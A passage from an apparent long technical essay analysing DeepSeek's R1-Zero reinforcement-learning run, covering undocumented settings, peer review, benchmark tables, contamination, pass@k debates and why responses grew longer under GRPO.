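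There is good evidence that leaked questions don't explain R1-Zero's ability in general. It scored 88.1% on CNMO 2024, a Chinese high-school olympiad that DeepSeek says took place after the training data cutoff. R1 also did well on newer American contests, averaging 11.3 out of 15 on AIME 2025, but DeepSeek doesn't report R1-Zero's score on that test.

DeepSeek used AIME as its main validation set while developing the method, and compared several base models by their AIME results. R1-Zero's design therefore partly reflects what worked on AIME, which could somewhat inflate its AIME score even if no questions leaked into the training data.

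### Settings without the training code

The reports omit only a few settings, the most serious being R1-Zero's clipping parameter. DeepSeek gives a value of 10 for R1's first stage. A team that assumed the usual 0.2 for R1-Zero could get a much worse result and mistakenly blame the size of its model.

The training software is a bigger omission. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes it as four modules, which run as follows:

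1. The rollout module sends questions to many copies of the model, which write the responses. It keeps extra copies of the most heavily used sub-networks so that they don't hold up the rest.
2. The inference module runs the reference model, and a reward model if there is one, over the finished responses.
3. The rule-based reward module scores the responses.
4. The training module calculates the update. It sorts responses by length and packs them into fixed-size chunks, so that the chips waste little time on padding.

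Between stages, the software moves models that it doesn't need out of the chips' memory.

An experienced team could build something similar from the description, but it would have to make many decisions that the description leaves open. DeepSeek credits Daya Guo, one of the lead authors, with contributing to the stability of reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models, but does not describe that work. Anyone starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base would have to solve for themselves whatever problem he worked on.

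### Much of the detail is about R1

Several of the most informative analyses in DeepSeek's reports cover only R1, so R1-Zero is less thoroughly documented than the reports' length may suggest. DeepSeek measured how R1's reasoning grows with problem difficulty, from under 7,000 tokens on simple competition problems to over 18,000 on the hardest. It also gives R1's pass@64 on AIME 2024, which is 90.0%. R1-Zero's pass@64 would better show what pure reinforcement learning added, because R1 also learned from examples.

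Outsiders can fill some of these gaps by running the released weights, but for the training process they have to rely on DeepSeek's record of R1-Zero, which consists mainly of graphs of accuracy on AIME, average response length, accuracy on MATH by difficulty, and the frequency of certain words. The best-known R1-Zero response, the "aha moment", comes from an intermediate version of the model that DeepSeek hasn't released, and DeepSeek prints the response with several passages cut. By contrast, it prints long worked examples from R1's fine-tuning data.

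DeepSeek also revised R1-Zero's AIME 2024 score from 71.0% to 77.9% between versions, with no explanation beside the new figure. The majority-vote score stayed the same, although the first preprint labels it cons@64 and the caption to the later training graph refers to cons@16. The choice of version matters when comparing a new model with R1-Zero, because the 6.9-point difference is larger than the improvement many papers report.

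### The failures

DeepSeek's accounts of its failures are brief but valuable. Besides process reward models, the company tried *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores many possible continuations and became famous through the Go-playing program AlphaGo. DeepSeek prompted its model to divide an answer into tagged steps so that the search could try alternatives at each one. A value model, trained beforehand, estimated which alternatives were promising. DeepSeek then trained both models on the answers the search found and repeated the process.

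Training the model with tree search worked badly for two reasons. First, a partial answer has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend from each point, but the model could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. Second, the search depended heavily on the value model, which was hard to train well. DeepSeek found that tree search could help a finished model answer questions, but could not use it to improve the model over repeated rounds.

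DeepSeek gives no scores, model size or amount of computation for this attempt. It adds that its failures don't prove the methods can't work. The failures are mainly useful for showing other laboratories where to expect trouble.

The most frustrating omission is the lack of results for a 230-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek says that pure RL produced substantial gains on a 32-billion-parameter dense model, then on this one, and finally on the 671-billion-parameter model, but it publishes results only for the first and last. The missing results would have shown how well pure RL worked at an intermediate size, on a model with the same general design as R1-Zero's base.

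DeepSeek tested individual design choices only on smaller models. It compared PPO with GRPO on a 16-billion-parameter model and tested the language-consistency reward on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model. The reports therefore rely on small-scale findings to justify parts of the large run, even though researchers use these reports to check whether small-scale findings hold at large scale.

### What peer review changed

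R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek clarified the kinds of training data, toned down the human-like descriptions of its models and added information on safety. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from the AI company Hugging Face, called the review "a very welcome precedent" and argued that without this kind of openness it is very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks.

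The reviewers may not have asked for everything the supplement adds to the first preprint, since DeepSeek had eight months between the preprint and publication to extend the work.

The *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1* is slightly more cautious in tone than the January 2025 version. In the January abstract, DeepSeek wrote that "numerous powerful and intriguing reasoning behaviors" emerged naturally. The *Nature* abstract instead lists self-reflection, verification and changes of strategy, and DeepSeek now concludes that these behaviours "seemed to emerge organically". DeepSeek also acknowledges that R1's conversational, first-person style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. The *Nature* version still includes the "aha moment" and a remark about the "power and beauty" of reinforcement learning.

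Peer review is also limited for any run this large. The reviewers could inspect the data and question the analysis, but checking the central result directly would have taken another 101,000 GPU-hours. Review makes it more likely that DeepSeek's account is clear and consistent, though it is much weaker evidence that a second run would turn out the same way.

### The critique in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*

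An AI governance researcher thought the review had not gone far enough and published a critical commentary in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover* is the researcher's own summary of it. The researcher praises DeepSeek's technical contribution but objects to the opaque training data, the limits of the safety evaluation and some of the claims about innovation and cost. The researcher recommends mandatory, structured documentation of datasets, ethics review by people from several disciplines, and independent audits.

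The objection about data is the strongest. The author compares the paper to a report of a chemical experiment that doesn't name the reagents. DeepSeek gives categories and counts in its supplement, as the author accepts, but it doesn't say exactly where the questions came from, how it collected them or what copyright applies. The comparison is a little unfair, because DeepSeek does say that its bug-fixing problems came from GitHub issues and explains how it generated some of its puzzles. Still, nobody could reassemble the training set from these descriptions, so the comparison is right about reproducibility.

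DeepSeek tested R1 against 2,232 attack templates designed to get around a model's safeguards. R1's rate of unsafe responses rose from 25.2% to 85.9%, the largest increase among the models compared, and fell to 4.3% when DeepSeek added its external risk-control system. DeepSeek therefore published a result that reflects badly on its own model. The criticism that its safety tests are static still has some force, since real attackers adapt to a defence and a fixed set of templates can't. The attack test covers R1, so it provides little evidence about R1-Zero.

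Better dataset documentation would help answer questions about contamination and copyright. Anyone using R1-Zero as evidence about scale would benefit more from training code, checkpoints and a second run, which dataset documentation would not provide.

### Later runs, and whether anyone has repeated this one

Other developers have since released more complete records of smaller models. The Allen Institute for AI published its Olmo 3 models in 2025 with their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The collection includes a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Olmo 3 is a better subject than R1-Zero for studying how a habit develops during training.

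Other large releases tend to differ from R1-Zero in the training that came before reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect released the training software and environments for INTELLECT-3, which has 106 billion parameters, but fine-tuned the model on examples first. MiniMax also used supervised fine-tuning first for MiniMax-M1, an open-weight model with 456 billion parameters. Mistral, which kept the weights of Magistral Medium private, trained it with reinforcement learning and no reasoning examples from another model, but started from a model that already followed instructions.

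Olmo 3 is better documented than R1-Zero in almost every respect except scale, so "best documented" is too broad a description of R1-Zero. R1-Zero is unusual because it combines pure RL on a very large base model with downloadable weights, most of the settings, a cost estimate and a peer-reviewed account.

Ring-Zero, the trillion-parameter run, is a new experiment, not a repeat of R1-Zero. If both show the same effect, that is good reason to think the effect doesn't depend on one company's base model or data, but a difference between them could have many explanations. An exact repeat would need DeepSeek's questions and training software, and DeepSeek hasn't reported a second run of its own.

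We don't know how much R1-Zero's results depended on chance. Reinforcement learning involves randomness at every stage, from the order of the questions to the choice of each token, and early luck can affect what the model learns later. DeepSeek marks some benchmark results as statistically significant, with p below 0.01, but those tests compare finished models. They don't show whether a second training run would have scored 70% or 80% on AIME, or whether the model would have started writing "wait" at step 8,000, step 3,000 or not at all.

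## What did the training improve, and did it add new ability?

R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, or from fewer than 5 of the 30 questions right on an average attempt to more than 23. Taking the most common of 16 answers (cons@16) raised the final score to 86.7%, or 26 questions.

The training clearly made right answers much more frequent, but researchers disagree about how to explain such gains. R1-Zero may have learned to solve problems that its base model could not, which would mean that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it learned in pre-training. Or it may only have learned to reliably give answers that the base model gave occasionally, in which case its abilities would still be limited by pre-training.

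### Where the scores rose

The gains were largest on hard problems. *DeepSeek-R1* reports R1-Zero's accuracy during training on 500 MATH problems at five levels of difficulty. The model quickly reached 90–95% on the three easiest levels and stayed there. Its accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4, and from about 55% to 90% on level 5.

Part of the early rise may have come from learning the format. The base model scored 15.6% with an unfamiliar prompt, and some of its failures may have been correct solutions with the answer in the wrong place. DeepSeek doesn't separate formatting errors from mathematical ones. Learning the format can't explain most of the gain, though, because a model learns where to put its answer quickly, and R1-Zero was still improving after 8,000 steps.

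DeepSeek revised the final AIME score from 71.0% to 77.9%, a change too large to be sampling luck. With 30 questions and at least 16 attempts at each, random variation would typically move the average by less than two points. R1-Zero's other results, including 95.9% on MATH-500, 50.0% on LiveCodeBench and a Codeforces rating of 1444, are the same in the first preprint and the 2026 version. DeepSeek may have taken the earlier AIME score before performance jumped at step 8,200, but a later version of the model would probably have changed at least one of those other results too. DeepSeek may instead have rerun some of the tests with different settings.

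### An uneven set of skills

The table compares four models that share the same pre-training. V3 is DeepSeek's general assistant. A dash means DeepSeek's comparison gives no score.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | – | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | Olympiad mathematics | – | 43.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | – | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
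| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | – | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | – | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| Aider | Code edits in a set format | – | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 64.4 | 75.9 | 68.9 | 84.0 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 20.1 | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval | Following explicit instructions | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
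| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Open-ended requests | – | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero scores 9.3 points higher than the more polished R1 on CNMO and 4.3 points higher on GPQA Diamond. R1 seems to have fallen behind in its first training stage, which fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable chains of thought. After that stage, it scored 58.0% on CNMO, 66.1% on GPQA Diamond and 59.0% on AIME. Later training restored the AIME score, but the CNMO score stayed below R1-Zero's. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small size of this cold-start dataset. The drop also fits DeepSeek's earlier suspicion that copying tidy solutions narrows a model's search for good ways to reason. In programming, however, the LiveCodeBench score rose from 50.0% to 57.5% at the same stage.

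R1-Zero does worse than its base model on IF-Eval, which tests whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit. The only such instruction that R1-Zero's reward enforced was to use the tags and put the answer in the required place, so its 10,400 steps of training did nothing to preserve the model's ability to follow others.

Poor control of format probably explains the very low Aider score as well. Aider requires a model to present its code changes as a "diff", a strict notation for which lines to remove and which to add. R1-Zero almost completely fails Aider but slightly outscores DeepSeek-V3 on SWE-bench Verified, which also involves repairing existing code, so it more likely has trouble with the notation than with the programming. R1's Aider score rose from 25.6% to 44.8% when DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on general examples and software-engineering data.

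R1-Zero's programming performance drops sharply as problems get harder. On LiveCodeBench, it solves 98% of the easy problems, 59% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while R1 solves 34% of the hard ones.

The score on SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts, rose from 20.1% to 30.3%, even though R1-Zero's reinforcement learning supplied almost no such facts. Most likely, the base model had already learned many of them in pre-training, and this training made R1-Zero better at retrieving them.

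### Language mixing

R1-Zero sometimes switches between English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. DeepSeek suggests in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that this comes from the pre-training text, which is mostly in those two languages. The reward did not discourage switching.

For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. If the question is in English, a chain with 90 English words and 10 Chinese words earns 0.9. DeepSeek tested this reward on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model. Without it, the language became steadily less consistent during training. With it, the language stayed consistent, accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same, and accuracy in programming fell slightly.

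The small loss in programming is weak evidence that mixing languages helps reasoning, because adding any second reward to accuracy could cause a slight loss even if mixing had no benefit. Some people have still taken the loss to mean that mixing helps, perhaps because some ideas are shorter to express in one language than in the other. The experiment does show that language mixing isn't peculiar to pure RL, since the 7-billion-parameter model drifted into it after learning from examples that DeepSeek had cleaned of mixed language.

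### How much weight can the scores bear?

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions. If we treat them as a sample of all the questions the contest might have set, the standard error on a score of 77.9% could be as large as 7.6 points. The 1.9-point difference between R1-Zero and R1 on this test therefore doesn't show that either model is better. The 62-point rise during training is far too large for the choice of questions to explain.

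Contamination is harder to rule out, because there is no AIME 2025 score for R1-Zero to compare with its AIME 2024 score. Other models' results on the two contests give some indirect evidence:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.2% | 22% |
| OpenAI o1 | 79.2% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 75% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero | 22.3% | 18.1% |

DeepSeek-V3 dropped by 17 points on the newer contest, while the two OpenAI models held steady or improved. Leaked questions in the pre-training text would produce this kind of drop, but the contest has so few questions that it could also be chance. R1 has the same pre-training and dropped by only 5 points, so leaks can account for at most a small part of its score. Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero, a small model that DeepSeek trained with pure RL, also kept most of its performance, and R1-Zero probably would have too.

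Contamination may have contributed to the gain, even though the base model had read the same text and scored only 15.6%. The SimpleQA result suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model better at retrieving stored facts, so it might also make it better at retrieving a partly memorized solution. R1-Zero's high score on CNMO 2024, a contest held after the data cutoff, is better evidence against contamination.

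Comparing R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3 does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Both started from V3-Base, but V3 had its own fine-tuning, which included reasoning examples generated by a model from the R1 series, according to DeepSeek's technical report on V3. V3's 39.2% on AIME therefore already includes some of the benefit of the training it is meant to be a control for. The 15.6% AIME score at the start of R1-Zero's run is a fairer baseline, but DeepSeek gives no starting score for GPQA Diamond, CNMO or any of the programming tests.

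ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, independently tested both models in January 2025. R1-Zero scored about 14% and R1 about 16%, so R1's extra stages of training added little on these puzzles. Both models scored well above GPT-4o, which got about 5%, but far below their own results in mathematics.

### What many attempts reveal

Pass@1 does not show whether training added a new ability or made an existing one more reliable. If a base model has a 5% chance of solving a certain problem on each attempt, it has a 1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Training that raises pass@1 on this problem from 5% to 80% looks like it added a new skill, even though the base model could already solve the problem.

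Pass@k makes these rare successes visible, and a larger k reveals rarer ones.

| Chance per attempt | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 64% |

Researchers normally estimate pass@k by generating a larger number of responses, n, and counting the correct ones, c. The estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

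where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses out of n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k responses contains no correct one. If 2 of 128 responses are correct, pass@64 comes to about 75%.

A trained model can score higher than its base model on pass@1 but lower on pass@k. For example, if the base model solves each of two test problems 5% of the time, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@64 is 96%. If training raises the success rate to 80% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 40% but pass@64 falls to 50%, because no number of attempts will solve the second problem.

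### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. Their paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, was a Best Paper Runner-up at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

They took models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning and compared each with its starting point. In mathematics, where all the trained models came from pure RL, the starting points were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, with no worked examples to help the base model. Each model could write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt and had up to 1,024 attempts at each AIME question.

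The trained models scored much higher than the base models with one attempt (k = 1), but the base models caught up and moved ahead somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, two models with especially strong training began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models and still ended up behind. The results looked similar in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures, although those experiments started from instruction-tuned models.

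The base models also solved almost every problem that the trained models solved. Given many attempts at each question, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME questions at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. On a subset of LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

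Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model sample correct reasoning more efficiently but does not give it new reasoning. They suggest that the responses the base model already tends to give limit what the training can find. A language model can produce an enormous number of other responses, but nearly all of them are nonsense, so the training reinforces good responses that are already likely and rarely comes across a good one of a new kind. When they tested a model trained on R1's outputs rather than by reinforcement learning, its pass@k stayed above the base model's at every k tested, presumably because the examples came from a stronger model.

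DeepSeek's own explanation of R1-Zero is close to this. *DeepSeek-R1* says that pre-trained models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and that V3-Base can generate plausible candidate solutions from which reinforcement learning picks out the good ones. But it also refers to "novel reasoning capabilities". As Yue and colleagues point out, *DeepSeekMath* had reported a similar pattern a year earlier, for one instruction-tuned model and two mathematics benchmarks.

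### Weak points in the evidence

The base models were sometimes guessing. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random 1,024 times would find the right answer to about 64% of the questions. A language model's guesses aren't uniform, but a single correct answer in a thousand attempts may still be weak evidence that it can solve the problem.

To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed 12 AIME questions that the model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, and the curves kept a similar shape. They then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest remaining questions, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had solved seven of these. They set one aside as ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one valid chain of thought. On GSM8K, 24 out of 25 did. Programming problems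 provide a further check, since code that passes every test is very unlikely to be a guess.

Even so, judging a chain of thought by eye is difficult. One of the two base-model solutions that they print as correct contains errors that cancel out. In a question about 900 residents who own various combinations of four things, the model needs the sum 195 + 367 + 562 + 900, which is 2,024, but writes 1,924. It then needs 437 + 468, which is 905, but writes 805. Both sums are too small by 100, so the difference between them is right and the model reaches the correct answer, 73. The formula is valid and the errors could be a slip, but the working is still wrong. The case for latent ability on the hardest questions rests on a handful of solutions like this one.

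A second line of evidence uses *perplexity*, which measures how unlikely the tokens of a text are, on average, under a given model. Yue and colleagues measured the base model's perplexity on responses written by its trained version and found it about as low as on the base model's own most typical responses. They infer that the base model could easily have written them. The test covered only two AIME questions, and an average can hide a few very unlikely tokens. Suppose that a 1,000-token solution depends on five decisive tokens, each with a probability of 1%, and that the rest each have a probability of 90%. Its perplexity is 1.14, barely above the 1.11 it would be if every token had a probability of 90%, but the chance of choosing all five decisive tokens is one in ten billion.

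The length and variety of the training may matter more than either objection. In a controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Stage | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| Step 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| Step 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
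| Step 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@256 falls as training goes on, which supports the claim that the training narrows what a model can solve. But each step used 128 problems, so by step 450 the model had gone through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. Between steps 150 and 450, its accuracy rose by 16 points on those problems but only 3 points on new ones. This looks a lot like overfitting. R1-Zero went through its questions somewhere between 1.6 and four times, and they covered many more subjects.

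At step 150 there was hardly any narrowing. Three of the six algorithms had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on new problems, and all six did at least as well as the base model on MATH-500. The differences are mostly a point or less, which is too small to show that the training added ability, but the results do show that training doesn't inevitably reduce it.

Sampling 32 responses per question during training instead of 8 raised pass@k at high values of k. Adding a KL penalty of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably. R1-Zero's training used a KL penalty of the same size, but it regularly replaced the reference model, which may have made the penalty less harmful. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained at larger scale would eventually overtake the base model.

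### Replies from other experiments

*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) appears to report the opposite result, but its findings are compatible with either side of the argument because the experiment stopped at k = 16. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed clearly ahead of their starting points at every k tested, which the paper takes as a sign of new reasoning patterns. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the lead shrank as k grew. The base models in the other study often needed many more than 16 attempts to catch up. If a base model gives an answer 1% of the time, there is an 85% chance that 16 attempts will not produce it.

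ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, is a more serious reply. Its team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and, like DeepSeek, replaced the reference model during the run. The trained model outperformed the starting model over a wide range of k, and it solved some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were clearest where the starting model was weakest, as on some logic puzzles. On several mathematics benchmarks, the team saw the same lack of expansion that Yue and colleagues had described.

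The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Pre-training text is full of mathematics, so a base model can already solve most contest problems at least occasionally, and training has less to add there than on unusual kinds of puzzles. ProRL shows that reinforcement learning can extend what a model is able to do, at least after distillation. It doesn't test pure RL, because its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned from R1's outputs.

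### The missing curve for R1-Zero

None of these experiments used a model close to the size of R1-Zero. The largest model in the study by Yue and colleagues had 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek's reports contain no pass@k curve for V3-Base or R1-Zero, only the single pass@64 figure for R1.

The published scores don't show how many of the 30 questions the base model could solve given many attempts. R1-Zero's majority vote was right on 26 of them, so its pass@16 must be at least 86.7%. For the base model, we have only a pass@1 of 15.6% at the start of training. If that success was spread evenly over the questions, the base model would solve practically all of them within 64 attempts. If it came from a few questions that the model always solved, pass@64 would also be about 15.6%. The true figure is somewhere in between, and the lower end is implausible because the 7-billion-parameter model, which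 is much smaller, solved 23 questions.

The number of attempts R1-Zero made at each training question limits how it could have gained new abilities. It made between about 26 and 64, depending on which of DeepSeek's figures is right. If the base model solved a question once in a thousand attempts and did not improve during training, the chance of even one success would have been about 3% to 6%. Because the model did improve, what it learned on easier questions could have raised its chances on harder ones until it began to earn rewards on those too. This is the most plausible way for a long run to go beyond its base model, and it has less chance to work in a short run on a narrow set of problems.

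Outsiders could measure the missing curve, since the weights of both models are public. Giving each model 1,024 attempts at 30 questions would take about 61,000 responses, a little over 1% of what R1-Zero generated in training. AIME would be a poor test, because the base model may already solve nearly every question in that many attempts and guessing works too well. Difficult programming problems and unfamiliar logic puzzles would be more informative. The comparison should also report the number of tokens, because R1-Zero's responses are far longer than its base model's. Sixty-four long responses may use as much computation as several hundred short ones, and the base model should get those extra attempts.

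## Why did the responses grow longer?

R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. According to DeepSeek, the model learned to think longer because this helped it find right answers. Other possible causes are that DeepSeek doubled the length limit late in the run and that a common version of GRPO penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones.

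### The curve

The graph in *DeepSeek-R1* shows the average length of R1-Zero's responses to its training questions at each step, so it combines right and wrong answers across mathematics, code, science and logic. DeepSeek describes a steady rise and then a "significant jump" at step 8,200, but gives no table of values.

A few very long responses can raise the average length a lot. If 5% of responses ran to the original limit of 32,768 tokens, they would account for about 1,600 tokens of the average. A rising curve could mean that the typical response got longer, or that more responses rambled until they reached the limit.

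Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured response lengths before and after the run. They gave 500 questions from MATH to both V3-Base and R1-Zero, and excluded responses that reached the length limit.

| Type of response | V3-Base | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |
| Badly formatted | 881 | 7,870 | 8.9 times |

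These "string lengths" are probably measured in characters. An English token is roughly four characters, so R1-Zero's correct answers would average a little over a thousand tokens on these fairly easy questions. Rambling can't fully explain the growth, since responses that finished normally also grew about eightfold.

### Thinking time that earns reward

DeepSeek argues that a longer chain of thought gives the model room to check its work and try another approach. By this account, longer responses are right more often, so reinforcement learning makes them more common. DeepSeek describes the growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation".

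GRPO can make responses longer without any bonus for length. For example, a model might write 8 short and 8 long responses to a question, and get 2 of the short ones and 6 of the long ones right. Half the responses are right, so each right response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages add up to 2 − 6 = −4 for the short responses and 6 − 2 = +4 for the long ones, so the update favours long responses. If 4 of each kind had been right, both totals would be zero.

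*Cliff* (2026), a paper on training models from the first mistake in a response, generalises this. If every token receives its response's full advantage, the pressure on length in a group is the sum of each response's advantage times its length. Because the advantages add up to zero, this sum simplifies to

pressure = N × A × (average length of right responses − average length of wrong responses),

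where N is the number of right responses and A is the advantage of each. The pressure is towards longer responses only when the right ones are longer than the wrong ones. Padding earns nothing.

R1-Zero's wrong answers to the MATH questions are 65% longer than its right ones, so the formula seems to predict that training would shorten its responses. At first sight, this contradicts DeepSeek's explanation. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), a much smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters and trained with GRPO, also tends to write longer responses when it is wrong.

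The contradiction can disappear once we compare responses to the same question, as GRPO does. Liu and colleagues suggest that hard questions lead to both longer responses and more errors. Here is an invented example with 16 responses to each of two questions.

| | Right responses | Their average length | Wrong responses | Their average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 12 | 1,200 | 4 | 1,000 |
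| Hard question | 4 | 9,000 | 12 | 8,000 |
| Both together | 16 | 3,150 | 16 | 6,250 |

On both questions, the right responses are longer than the wrong ones, so GRPO pushes towards longer responses. But when the responses to the two questions are pooled, the wrong ones are almost twice as long as the right ones.

### Is a longer attempt at the same question better?

At least for R1, longer chains of thought were more accurate only up to a point. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 chains of thought from R1 for each of the 30 AIME 2024 questions and sorted them into five groups by length. On many questions, accuracy rose with length, reached a peak and then fell. Accuracy followed the same pattern when they rescaled the lengths for each question and combined all 30.

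They found the same pattern in multiplication, testing 40 pairs of numbers at each size with six attempts per pair. R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed above twelve digits, however long it reasoned. Between seven and eleven digits, accuracy rose and then fell as its reasoning got longer.

This pattern fits DeepSeek's explanation. While most of a model's responses are shorter than the best length, longer ones are right more often, so training lengthens them. Once most are longer than that, training should shorten them. But Marjanović and colleagues studied R1, which had learned from written examples as well as from rewards, and they tested only the finished model. DeepSeek hasn't published the same comparison for R1-Zero at any point in its training.

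The fall after the peak doesn't prove that extra thinking causes errors, since a response may be long because the model took a wrong approach early and kept trying to make it work. But Marjanović and colleagues did find cases where R1 reached the right answer, wrongly rejected it while checking and settled on a different one. They caution that their results aren't evidence against giving models more time on problems that short chains of thought can't solve.

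Cutting off the reasoning is a more direct test. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, R1 used 1,388 tokens on average with no limit. Marjanović and colleagues stopped its reasoning at fixed budgets between 64 and 1,024 tokens and made it answer immediately. They could nearly halve its tokens with little loss of accuracy, so a good part of R1's reasoning on easy questions is unnecessary. Reinforcement learning with R1-Zero's kind of reward does little to shorten it, because a right answer gets the same reward whether it takes 700 tokens or 1,400.

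DeepSeek's own comparison suggests that longer responses help more on hard problems. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 averaged 8,793 thinking tokens and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Taking the majority answer from 16 GPT-4o responses used more tokens in total than one R1 response but barely improved GPT-4o's result. DeepSeek argues that a model can correct its mistakes within one long attempt but can't build on earlier work across separate short ones. This is plausible, although the two models differ in much more than response length.

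### The doubled length limit

DeepSeek says that accuracy and response length both jumped at step 8,200 "as a result" of the doubled limit on response length. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that responses grew longer solely through the model's own adaptation.

Under the old limit, some responses with good reasoning earned no accuracy reward. The model gives its final answer at the end of a response, so the grading program found no answer in a response that hit the limit. Such a response usually lost the format reward too, because it never reached the closing tags.

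Take a question on which 6 of 16 responses would be right with enough room, but 3 of those 6 need 40,000 tokens. Leaving out the format reward, the advantages are:

| Response | Limit of 32,768 | Limit of 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, short enough for either limit | +2.08 | +1.29 |
| Right, needs 40,000 tokens | −0.48 | +1.29 |
| Wrong | −0.48 | −0.77 |

Under the old limit, training makes the 40,000-token solutions less likely, just as it does with errors. Under the new one, it reinforces them.

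Some of the jump in length would also have happened without any further learning, because responses that the old limit would have cut off could now continue. If 5% of responses had been hitting the old limit and all of them continued to the new one, the average would have risen immediately by about 1,600 tokens.

The jump in accuracy on AIME probably has another explanation. DeepSeek doesn't state what cap it used for the AIME scores on its training graph, but it capped responses at 32,768 tokens in its benchmark tests. If the same cap applied to the graph, R1-Zero had the same token limit on the test before and after step 8,200, and the improvement must have come from what it learned under the new training limit.

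The timing suggests that the new limit contributed to the later growth, because the other scheduled change, replacing the reference model every 400 steps, would have fallen at steps 8,000 and 8,400, not 8,200. But we can't measure how much it contributed without a second run that kept the old limit. The limit also can't explain the earlier growth, because it stayed the same for the first 8,200 steps.

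Limits on text length also make small experiments hard to compare with R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues did some of their work with Qwen2.5-Math models, which can handle only about 4,000 tokens at a time, so those models' responses could not grow as long as R1-Zero's, whatever reward was used in training.

### Dividing by length

The third possible cause lies in how GRPO adds up the contributions of individual tokens. In *DeepSeekMath*, the main part of the objective is

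(1/G) × Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) × Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ),

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i and ρᵢₜ is the probability ratio for its t-th token. The factor 1/|oᵢ| turns a sum over tokens into an average. When the ratios are 1, as they are just after a rollout, each token has a weight of Aᵢ/|oᵢ|.

In a group with 4 right responses and 12 wrong ones, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. The weights per token, in thousandths, are then:

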